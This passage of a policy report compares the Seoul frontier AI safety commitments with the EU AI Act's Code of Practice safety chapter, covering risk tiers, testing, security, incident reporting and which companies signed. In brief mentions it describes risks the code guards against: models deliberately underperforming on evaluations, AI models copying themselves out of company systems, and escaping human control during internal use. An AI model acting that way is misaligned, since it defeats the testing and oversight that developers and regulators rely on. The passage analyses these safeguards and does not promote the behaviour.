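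A precedent also does not establish where a measure came from. If a company's framework and the third draft both provide for testing at set points during training, the drafters may have borrowed the idea from the company, or both may have taken it from METR's 2023 proposal. The company may also have added it after reading an earlier draft, since several companies published their first frameworks in early 2025, while taking part in the consultation.

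The choice of the third draft also matters, because by March 2025 the drafters had revised the text twice in response to comments and had removed or softened some of the measures that companies opposed most. The third draft was therefore likely to be closer to existing practice than the first. Comparing all three drafts could have shown whether the match with existing practice improved as the lobbying went on.

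Still, the result suggests that Seoul may have helped the code indirectly. Only three companies had safety frameworks before the summit, so those frameworks alone could not have supplied five precedents for any measure. The pledge gave nine more companies a reason to write one. When the drafters proposed a measure in 2025, they could point to several companies that had already accepted something similar, which made it harder for the others to call the measure impossible.

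### Workable rules or the industry's own rules

On a favourable reading, existing practice made the code possible. The Act's duties were very general, the drafters had about nine months, and nobody had regulated these risks before. But companies had already tried out thresholds, evaluations and security levels, so the drafters could specify duties that engineers knew how to carry out. This is roughly what METR had hoped for in 2023. In *From Code to Compliance*, an analysis for interface, Soder and Prović (2025) call the code the world's first major effort to turn high-level AI safety principles into enforceable measures.

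One criticism is that companies wrote the standard by which the EU will judge them. Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute saw "considerable value" in making scattered practices consistent. But the third draft drew largely on what companies already did or had promised in international agreements, so Marcus expected it to serve more as a compliance tool than as a way to raise standards. Matt Davies, of the same institute, had warned after the Seoul summit that rules that begin as voluntary standards may end up largely the industry's own.

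The second draft, for example, proposed to judge a company's framework partly by whether it was comparable "in rigor, breadth, and depth" to those of similar companies. SaferAI gave the published frameworks a median score of 18%, so a company with a poor framework could have passed this test if its rivals' frameworks were no better.

The final chapter requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, and its effect depends largely on how the AI Office interprets that term. If it means the typical practice of the leading companies, they can together keep the standard low. If it means the best available method for each task, every company has something to improve, because none leads in everything. Campos expects the second result, in which companies can no longer pick the practices that suit them, and adds that the AI Office can raise the standard over time.

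The drafting history supports the critical reading mainly on disclosure, where lobbying weakened the code more than copying company practice did. Most of the leading companies already published their frameworks in full, so drafters who only copied existing practice would have kept the duty to do so. On security, manipulation and risk estimates, the drafters required more than most companies were doing, and those requirements stayed in the final text.

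## The Seoul commitments and the EU code compared

The safety and security chapter of the EU code runs to 40 pages, many times the length of the Seoul commitments. It has ten commitments, each divided into more specific measures, and four appendices. The chapter covers most of what is in the Seoul text and is usually stricter, mainly because companies must show the AI Office what they have done. But it requires them to disclose less to the public, and it leaves out Seoul's most direct promise, not to develop a dangerous model at all.

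The table pairs each part of the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, with its nearest counterpart in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues.

| Seoul commitments | Nearest part of the EU code | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble: publish a safety framework | Measures 1.1, 1.4 and 10.2: adopt a framework, give it to the AI Office, publish a summary if necessary | The regulator sees more and the public may see less |
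| Preamble: explain changes of approach in public | Measure 1.3: a changelog for every update and a framework assessment at least every 12 months | More precise, but no firm duty to publish the reasons |
| I: assess risks before deployment | Commitments 2 and 3, Appendices 1 and 3 | Four compulsory risks and minimum standards for tests |
| II: set thresholds for intolerable risk | Measure 4.1: measurable systemic risk tiers and a safety margin | More precise, but no outside input into the thresholds |
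| III: explain how to choose and apply safeguards | Commitments 5 and 6, Appendix 4 | Detailed security measures, open-ended rules on misuse |
| IV: continue only if the remaining risk is below the threshold, and otherwise do not develop or deploy | Measure 4.2: proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Adds withdrawal of released models, omits the final promise |
| V: keep investing and take account of best practice | Measure 8.2 on resources, and "state of the art" throughout | A higher standard |
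| VI: assign roles and sufficient resources | Commitment 8 | Four defined responsibilities |
| VII: be transparent in public and share further details with trusted actors | Commitments 7 and 10 | A full report for the AI Office, a summary for the public |
| VIII: explain how outsiders take part, if at all | Measures 1.1 and 7.2, Appendix 3.5 | A narrower explanation, but outside testing by default |
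| No counterpart | Commitment 9: report serious incidents | New |

### Identifying and testing risks

Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments lets each company choose which risks it assesses. The EU code takes what *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls a two-track approach. Every signatory must assess the risks of CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks in five broad areas, including public health and fundamental rights. The examples it must consider include major accidents, privacy, concentration of power and "non-human welfare".

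The company decides which of these other risks count as systemic. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Much weaker models can also discriminate or leak personal data, so a company could argue that neither problem qualifies. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the list a compromise and notes that the compulsory risks barely touch on fundamental rights, except through manipulation. The code still goes further than the Seoul text, which does not mention fundamental rights.

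The code's testing standards are much more demanding than Seoul's. A company must run a full assessment before release and lighter tests at points it chooses during development. In the full assessment, testers must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They also need adequate access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. They must have enough time too, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

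The code then requires the company to work out how each risk could lead to harm and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The Seoul commitments required neither step. The estimate can be a score such as "moderate" rather than a number, so a company can comply without stating how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. SaferAI found the same gap in the companies' own frameworks.

Many of these duties require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The code's glossary defines best practice as what providers accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". So a company cannot defend a weak method merely by showing that all its competitors use it. Under paragraph V of the Seoul commitments, companies only had to contribute to emerging best practice and take it into account.

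### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Both texts leave the decision to the company, but the EU code constrains it through systemic risk tiers, its counterpart to capability thresholds. For each compulsory risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For instance, if a model can already help a novice make a known pathogen, the company needs a further tier, such as helping an expert design a new pathogen. Anthropic's original promise to define ASL-4 in advance was similar.

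The company must also explain why using its tiers keeps the risk acceptable. Under the Seoul text, a company could choose a capability threshold without connecting it to any amount of harm.

The code requires the company to add an "appropriate" safety margin when it applies its tiers, but does not fix the margin's size. Suppose a tier begins when a model solves 50% of a set of laboratory problems, and the model solves 45%. The company might still have to treat the tier as reached, because users may find better ways to prompt the model after release, or the company's testers may have underestimated its ability.

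The code also requires developers to judge whether all of a model's risks are acceptable together, which is harder. There is no agreed way to add a moderate cyber risk to a moderate biological one, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this part of the field as underdeveloped.

The code requires companies to define their risk tiers in advance, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that this stops them from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. However, nothing in the code expressly prevents a company from raising a tier that a model has just crossed. The company must approve its framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, but Measure 1.3 allows later updates. It would have to explain the change, keep the framework at the state of the art and send the new version to the AI Office, which might receive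 it only after the release.

The code also omits part of Seoul's paragraph II, which says companies should set thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, and align them with relevant international agreements. Omitting the alignment provision has little effect today because governments never agreed on shared thresholds. Omitting the provision on outside input matters more, because a company can set its biological tier alone and still comply with the code.

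*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions of safety it has little power over. Lena adds that companies need not disclose, as decisions, what they count as a conclusive test or when they stop testing.

The criticism about power is sound, but the one about disclosure is too strong for companies that sign the code. They must give the AI Office a detailed justification for treating a model's risks as acceptable. They must also keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for relying on any particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, and provide both on request. But two companies can define and measure their tiers so differently that the AI Office cannot easily compare them.

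In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos accepts some of this discretion because AI risk management is too immature for regulators to set every threshold, but wants later rules to work towards explicit limits like those in aviation.

### The promise not to develop a model at all

Measure 4.2 lets a company continue with a model's development, release "and/or" use only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Read literally, this keeps the pause commitment, because a company that can never make the risks acceptable can't proceed. The measure goes further than Seoul in one respect, by expressly requiring companies to withdraw or recall a released model if necessary.

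The halt on development is weaker than it first appears, because the measure does not list pausing training among the actions to take when risks are unacceptable. The listed actions are to keep the model off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it; to add safeguards; and to assess the risks again. A company could argue that "and/or" lets it stop the release and continue training, or that it has to develop the model further to make it safer.

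The AI Office would have good arguments. Article 55 of the AI Act expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, and the code's recitals call for an interpretation that serves the aim of reducing systemic risk. But the AI Office would still have to establish a point that is already explicit in the Seoul commitments. Under paragraph IV, a company commits not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. Under the code, the company adds safeguards and reassesses the risk, but no measure specifies when it must conclude that these steps have failed.

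The code's scope creates a larger gap. As Papadatos notes in the AI Frontiers article, the AI Act regulates models placed on the EU market, so a model a company trains and uses only for its own research falls outside the code. A company could respond to an alarming test result by cancelling the release and keeping the model for internal work. The Seoul promise covers that model because it applies to development wherever it happens. Papadatos considers the gap crucial for loss of control, since a model could escape human control while only the company's staff are using it.

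Neither text has a marginal-risk clause, which would let a company judge its model's risk against the risk already posed by competitors' models. A company could try to include one in its criteria for acceptable risk, but under the code it would have to justify why the risk from its own model was acceptable, and pointing to a rival's carelessness would not be enough.

The code therefore preserves the promise not to release a dangerous model and puts that promise under a regulator's supervision. It only partly preserves the promise not to develop such a model.

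### Safeguards and security

Paragraph III of the Seoul commitments required companies to explain how they would choose and apply safeguards. The code requires safeguards strong enough to withstand deliberate attacks, but lets each company choose its own. Its examples include filtering training data, blocking dangerous answers and limiting access to vetted users. The code sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so the AI Office would have to decide case by case whether safeguards are strong enough.

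The code's rules against theft are more concrete than the Seoul commitments. In Seoul, companies promised "robust" controls for unreleased weights and investment in protection against hackers and insiders, but did not specify measures. The code requires companies to plan for outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They must also plan for insiders, including disgruntled employees and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The code does not name states as attackers, but companies must include any other attackers they expect.

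Appendix 4 lists measures such as a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks on staff, and a review, at least every six months, of who and what can access the weights. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitution to the AI Office.

The EU code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. The Seoul commitments had no such exemption. The exemption makes sense for a model that is weaker in every respect, since a thief could get a better one for free. It is harder to apply to a model that is weaker overall but stronger at virology, because the code does not specify which capabilities to compare.

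### Responsibility inside the company

Paragraph VI of the Seoul text required companies to assign roles and sufficient resources. The EU code defines four responsibilities and describes a structure that companies can adopt to meet Measure 8.1:

- A board committee or independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
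- Another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, supports and monitors that work.
- An auditor or similar officer tells the board or independent body whether the system is adequate.

The separation between executives is the most useful part because it gives someone whose job does not depend on releasing a model the authority to check the risk assessment. A company must also report how it decided to proceed. But the structure does not specify who makes the final decision, so it can still rest with a chief executive under commercial pressure.

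Several leading companies would have had to add to their published rules to match this structure. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found no oversight body in xAI's framework and no internal or external audit function in either Meta's or xAI's.

A company may choose a different structure, and phrases such as "as suitable" leave room for dispute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification. It gives companies a detailed checklist, partly based on practice in other safety-critical industries.

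The code is weaker on whistleblowers. It mentions not retaliating against staff who take their concerns to the authorities, but only as one example of a healthy "risk culture". Soder and Prović note that earlier drafts had whistleblower provisions and that the final text refers instead to the existing EU directive, which probably would not protect employees in the United States. The chairs seem to have recognised the problem. In their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel and allow anonymous communication.

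### Outside influence and outside testing

Measure 1.1 closely follows the wording of Seoul's paragraph VIII on outside involvement, but its scope is narrower. Paragraph VIII covers how outsiders are involved in assessing a model's risks, the adequacy of the company's framework, and the company's adherence to that framework. Measure 1.1 covers only how outsiders influence the decision to proceed, other than through the results of independent evaluations. A company that lets no outsider check whether it follows its own framework would not have to mention this under Measure 1.1.

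The code requires companies to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models before release. In Seoul, companies affirmed external red-teaming as a best practice but set no rule on who should do it or when. One exception in the code is for a company that searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

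The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have completed the code's full assessment process or have been on the market before 10 July 2025. An older model can thus serve as the reference without having met the code's standards, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The loophole is narrow, because the company needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which it usually has only for its own models, and the new model cannot score materially higher than the reference model on relevant tests.

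After release, unless the same exemption applies, a company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. If evaluators follow the rules on responsible disclosure, the company may not retaliate against them or delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, barring exceptional circumstances. None of the twelve company frameworks that SaferAI studied had included a promise of such freedom to publish.

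The definition of independence matters because a company that chooses its own evaluator may prefer a lenient one. In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The proposal received positive feedback and some concerns, and the AI Office may still change its views.

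### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The Seoul commitments do not require companies to report incidents. Under Commitment 9 of the EU code, a company has between two and 15 days to send a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
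|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then send an update on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

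The code's duty to explain changes to a framework also closely parallels the Seoul preamble, which required companies to give their reasons "through public updates". Measure 1.3 requires a changelog with every update, explaining how and why the company changed its framework. The company must give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework and each update within five business days of approving it internally. The AI Office can then compare the versions itself, without having to rely on a company's own list of notable changes, such as the one from which Anthropic omitted its marginal-risk clause in 2024.

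The code also limits how signatories can change their frameworks. Any new version must still satisfy the code, whereas the Seoul preamble arguably allowed any change that a company explained.

The company must also assess its framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. It must consider whether the framework will suit its models over the coming year, record each time it failed to follow the framework, and plan how to correct any risk of future failures. The code does not expressly require the company to send this assessment to the AI Office, so the record of failures might stay inside the company unless the AI Office asks for it.

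The framework could be fairly brief, because Measure 1.1 requires only a "high-level description" of many processes. METR (2025) interprets the measure broadly in its template for companies, which includes sections on resources, risk culture, incident response and record keeping.

The AI Office relies on the Model Report for evidence about a particular model. In it, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable and what could make that explanation fail. The company must also provide all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. These samples could reveal a badly designed test that a summary score would hide. Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments let companies decide when it was "appropriate" to share such details with trusted actors.

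The code entitles the public to much less information. Under Measure 10.2, companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information, and they need not summarize a Model Report if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The Seoul commitments also allowed companies to withhold commercial information, but only if the harm from disclosing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society, a condition the code drops.

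CSET criticises the measure for significantly reducing public scrutiny, but in the AI Frontiers article, Papadatos calls the summaries a significant improvement because several companies had published no framework and others had released models without safety results. Papadatos is right about the companies that published nothing, but treats publication as a firmer duty than the text does. The companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework are still bound by that commitment, but no regulator can enforce it.

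### A biological threshold just before release

A hypothetical company has accepted both texts and plans to release a model in ten business days. Its framework treats a model as dangerous if it can guide someone with basic biology training through making a known pathogen. A late test shows that the model can do this.

| Step | Seoul commitments | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework in place | The company has published its threshold. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025. | The company approves its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets unredacted access within five business days of approval. |
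| 2. Dangerous result | The company compares the result with its threshold. It has no deadline and need not tell anyone. | The company applies its tier with a safety margin and finds the risk unacceptable. It keeps a record but has no deadline for telling the AI Office. |
| 3. Hold and safeguards | The company follows its own process and adds safeguards. | The company holds the release, adds safeguards and strengthens security if needed. |
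| 4. New assessment | The company judges the remaining risk. It has affirmed external red-teaming as a best practice, but has no duty to arrange it at this stage. | The company identifies and analyses the risks again. Outside evaluators test the model unless an exception applies. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. |
| 5a. Risk now acceptable | The company may release the model without notifying anyone. | The company may release the model. The AI Office gets the Model Report by the release date, or an interim report without delay and the full one up to 15 business days late. |
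| 5b. Risk still too high | The company does not develop or deploy the model at all. | The company does not release the model. On a literal reading it also stops development. It owes no Model Report. |
| 6. Public information | The company explains publicly how it applied its commitments, with exceptions and no deadline. It gives withheld details to trusted actors, such as its home government, as appropriate. | The company publishes a summary if necessary, with no fixed deadline. |
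| 7. After release | The company continues to assess risks, with no fixed interval. | The company monitors the model and normally updates its report at least every six months. The AI Office gets each update within five business days of approval. |

The code would probably delay this release. Even if the new safeguards were ready immediately, a 20-day outside test would end ten business days after the planned date. The company could save time by reusing earlier results that were still valid, but it would need new evidence that the safeguards worked. Under the Seoul commitments, it could keep to its schedule if its own staff decided within ten days that the remaining risk was low enough.

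The permitted delay in reporting weakens the regulator's position. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it may receive only an interim report at first. That report must explain why the risk is acceptable but does not have to include the full test results. The public could therefore use the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the evidence about its biological capabilities.

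A different problem arises if the safeguards fail and the company doesn't release the model. The Model Report is due only when a company releases a model, and the code has no separate duty to alert the AI Office when a model crosses a tier. The AI Office might still find out indirectly, because the framework must include up-to-date forecasts of when the company expects a model to exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far. But a forecast is a poor substitute for a prompt warning that dangerous weights now exist and someone might steal them.

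Some companies had promised more than this. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed protections above ASL-2, and Google DeepMind promised to share relevant information with government authorities when a model reached a critical capability level. Z.ai had published no framework but reported a formal policy of promptly telling a regulator if tests showed an unacceptable risk. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body. The final code does not include the stricter practice.

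The choice of safeguards is another weak point, because the framework again needs only a "high level" description of what the company would do at each tier. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* recommended linking each capability threshold to named responses. For example, a promise to block instructions for making listed pathogens, and to give only vetted biologists access to an unfiltered version, would give the AI Office much more to check than a promise of "strong protections against misuse".

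The version for vetted users would need its own assessment, because it could give them help that the public version refuses. GovAI found that evaluations have mostly covered ordinary public releases, and trusted-access programmes less consistently. It also recommended a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with biological tasks, since companies use different methods and baselines.

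If someone later used the model in an attack that killed a person, the EU code would give the company ten days from learning of the model's involvement to send its first incident report. The Seoul commitments would not require it to report the death to anyone.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

The dimensions that Abbott and colleagues used to measure legalization show how far the commitments hardened.

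| Dimension | Seoul commitments | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | None in law | Moderate |
| Precision | Low overall, but high on the final duty to stop | High on procedure, low on acceptable risk |
| Delegation | None | Fairly high |

The code rates only moderate on obligation because it is voluntary, although the Article 55 duties behind it are binding. A company that departs from the code must still meet those duties another way, while a company that ignores the Seoul commitments breaks a promise but no legal duty.

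The code's precision is harder to rate. Soder and Prović, one of whom works at the AI Office, find the code more prescriptive than earlier voluntary texts and note that its timelines and formal structures leave less room for interpretation. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) objects that the code gives companies too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working system. Both assessments are fair, since the code sets exact deadlines for incident reports but doesn't specify how much help with a pathogen is too much. It is also less precise than the Seoul text about the duty to stop development.

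The largest change is in what is delegated to the AI Office, which receives the evidence and can issue guidance that shapes how companies must read the code. Its planned scores for outside evaluators would add detail that the drafters left open. However, each company still sets its own tiers. To challenge a tier, the AI Office would have to show that the tier does not keep systemic risk acceptable, and neither the Act nor the code quantifies that standard.

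## Who signed the EU code and what a signature changes

Nine of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have also signed the EU code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, so a signature mainly changes how a company shows the AI Office that it complies.

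### The two lists compared

The table combines the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), as it stood in September 2026, with METR's record of which Seoul signatories published a safety framework.

| | Signed the EU code | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA |
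| Published none, or another kind of document | IBM, Mistral AI | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Mistral's signature is the most surprising, because its leadership had called for delaying parts of the AI Act only a month before the Commission published its first list of signatories. TechInformed reported that most of the largest AI companies signed despite misgivings, so a signature is weak evidence that a company likes the rules.

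The list has changed since then, but not for any Seoul signatory. The European Commission's version of 4 August 2025 had 26 names, plus xAI. Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and AI Studio Delta joined later, and eight small firms disappeared from the list, leaving 21 names plus xAI. It is unclear whether the eight withdrew or the Commission removed them.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of safety. Thirteen of the 21 companies never signed the Seoul commitments, and many are small developers for whom the chapters on transparency and copyright matter most. Any current or future provider of a general-purpose model may sign, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). A company that neither has nor plans a systemic-risk model may voluntarily sign the safety and security chapter, but it should specify which of its models the chapter will cover. IBM's and Cohere's signatures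 therefore do not show that either company has a model subject to the systemic-risk duties.

### Refusing to sign and having no reason to sign

Of the eleven Seoul signatories missing from the list, Meta appears to be the only one that refused publicly. The systemic-risk rules may not cover the others' models, because the companies trained them with too little computing power or do not offer them in the EU. Or the companies may have a covered model and prefer to show compliance in another way.

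Developers often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights in a model by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model small enough for a phone might have 3 billion weights and be trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would take about 2.7 × 10²³ operations. That is less than a thirtieth of the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk, but still above 10²³, where CSET says the rules for general-purpose models begin. The developer would therefore have to meet the duties on transparency and copyright but not those on safety. Samsung, whose published safety document concerns on-device AI, may well be in this position.

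Meta was already building models above the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations a year before it rejected the code. Its Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Zhipu is harder to classify because it competes with the leading developers but has not explained its absence from the code or its missing framework. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not for models with systemic risk. If Zhipu offers a model above the threshold in the EU, making it free to download would therefore not exempt the company. It is similarly unclear how to classify NVIDIA, MiniMax and the remaining companies, and it would be unfair to count them all as refusals.

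### Meta's objections and xAI's partial signature

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the code, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign it. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports his two main objections, that the code creates legal uncertainties for developers and that it contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also shared European critics' fear that the rules would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe".

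ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reports the official reply that companies outside the code would have to show compliance by other means and might face more scrutiny. The reply describes the consequences of refusing to sign but doesn't answer the complaint about scope. The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge gives a better answer, pointing out that the code is not meant to create new obligations or extend existing ones.

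Kaplan is right that the code contains much that is not in the Act. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, systemic risk tiers or a board committee. But the Act called for a code because its own wording was so general, and a company that considers a measure excessive can decline to sign.

The objection is stronger against how the Commission uses the code with companies that don't sign. In its FAQ, the Commission expects them to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" against the code. Meta may therefore still have to account for each difference from a code it rejected. Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty is also fair, since nobody has defined how much risk is acceptable, but refusing to sign leaves Meta with Article 55, which is even vaguer.

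De Biase (2026) reports in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that Meta did accept a separate EU code on the transparency of AI-generated content.

xAI chose a middle course. In a post on X in July 2025 it expressed support for AI safety, but called the copyright provisions an over-reach and other requirements harmful to innovation. The Commission had already confirmed that companies could adopt parts of the code, according to MLex's *AI model providers told they can opt out*. Its reply to xAI was correspondingly mild: the company must show "via alternative adequate means" that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

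xAI's signature commits it to as much on severe risks as OpenAI's does, but xAI may have to do more to comply, because its framework scored about half as high in SaferAI's study as those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

When the first list of signatories appeared, the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused and kept its access to the European market. But the Commission did offer advantages to companies that signed, and the alternative was designed to take more work.

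### The legal effect, step by step

1. The duties come first. Article 53 covers transparency and copyright for general-purpose models, and Article 55 covers those with systemic risk. Both bind providers directly.
2. The authorities assess the code. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reproduces the version of Article 56 that applied in 2025, under which the AI Office and the AI Board had to publish an assessment of whether a code covered these duties. On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that this one did, according to CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The Board agreed.
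3. A company signs. Someone with authority to bind it, such as a senior executive, completes a form. There is no deadline. The company may leave out a chapter, but it then loses the benefits of signing for the duties which that chapter covers.
4. The AI Office supervises the signatory mainly by monitoring whether it adheres to the code.
5. A company that does not sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, at any stage of their life, because the AI Office knows less about how it works.

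Step 4 is not a guarantee. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the code's objectives, which include the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. CSET was mistaken when it wrote in July 2025 that signatories would have a "presumption of conformity", which would require the AI Office to treat a company that followed the code as compliant until someone proved otherwise.

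Suppose two companies each release a model that only their own staff have tested, although qualified outside evaluators were available and neither of the code's exceptions applied. Only one company has signed the code. The signatory has clearly departed from it, but the AI Office would still have to decide whether the company broke Article 55, which requires state-of-the-art evaluation and does not mention outside evaluators. The other company has broken no promise to the EU, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that internal testing was good enough, and the AI Office would probably begin by asking why the code calls for outside evaluation. Both companies face the same legal question, and either could win or lose.

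Signing therefore makes supervision more predictable but does not lighten the underlying duty. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The Act partly supports this, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

The Commission also promised that, at the start, the AI Office would assume good faith if a signatory had not yet put every measure into practice, and would help it to do so. The FAQ gives the cybersecurity measures as an example of what might take time. This was a sensible concession so soon after the code's publication, but it set no date by which a signatory had to be ready.

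Since then the difference between signing and not signing has narrowed in one respect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office's August 2026 requests showed that it expected providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so this is an informed reading, but the expectation it describes goes further than the law, which requires compliance with the Act, not with the chapters. Companies that sign can still face questions. The Commission's November inquiries about safety incidents, which Uuk reported, went to two signatories.

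### The Signatory Taskforce and the right to withdraw

Signatories also get regular contact with the regulator through the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is meant to help companies apply the code consistently. Werner (2026) reports in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* that membership is optional and that most signatories joined. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the group discussed model safety, systemic risk management, and copyright, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

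The chance to influence how the code is interpreted may matter more to a company than the lighter paperwork. The code leaves many terms open, such as an "appropriate" safety margin, and companies that discuss them with the AI Office may help shape what they come to mean. Meta has given up that chance, although the resulting interpretations may affect how the AI Office judges Meta's own measures. The drawback for everyone else is that the companies taking part have the strongest interest in a lenient interpretation.

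A signatory may withdraw at any time, and the FAQ lists no conditions for doing so. It would still have its duties under the Act. The company would move from step 4 to step 5 and would have to justify its own methods to a regulator that knew it had just abandoned the recognised ones. By contrast, a company that left the Seoul commitments would have no further duties under them and would not have to explain itself to anyone.

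The right to withdraw probably matters less than the need for signatories to consent again when the code changes. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, but signatories will only be "invited" to sign an updated text. A stricter version would not bind them automatically, and it is unclear how much an old signature would then be worth. The AI Office can avoid part of this problem by issuing guidance on the existing terms, because guidance needs no new signatures.

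### Which companies each instrument reaches

Nine companies have signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code. Eight are North American and one is French, a much narrower group than the four-region membership the UK government celebrated at Seoul. None of the seven Seoul signatories from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates has signed the code. DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed neither the commitments nor the code.

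Some of the wide participation in the Seoul pledge was nominal, since only two of those seven companies, Naver and G42, went on to publish a safety framework. Even so, critics can hold Zhipu or MiniMax to the pledge, whereas they have no comparable promise from either company under the code.

The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, regardless of what the company has signed or where it is based. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has the same duties under Article 55 as OpenAI. A Korean company that serves only Korean customers does not have these duties.

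The code could still improve safety outside Europe. CSET argues that training a model above the threshold costs so much that providers are unlikely to build a separate one for each jurisdiction. This argument is convincing for work done on the model itself, such as removing dangerous material from its training data or protecting its weights from theft, but less so for filters and access restrictions, which a company can apply only to European users.

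## Framework revisions after the EU code

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their safety frameworks within eleven weeks of the EU code's publication, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. All three loosened earlier promises, some of which the code keeps. Anthropic made the largest change by withdrawing its general commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough.

### xAI and Google DeepMind in late 2025

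While Stelling and colleagues were still scoring the frameworks, xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions of theirs, so the researchers compared the old texts with the new ones.

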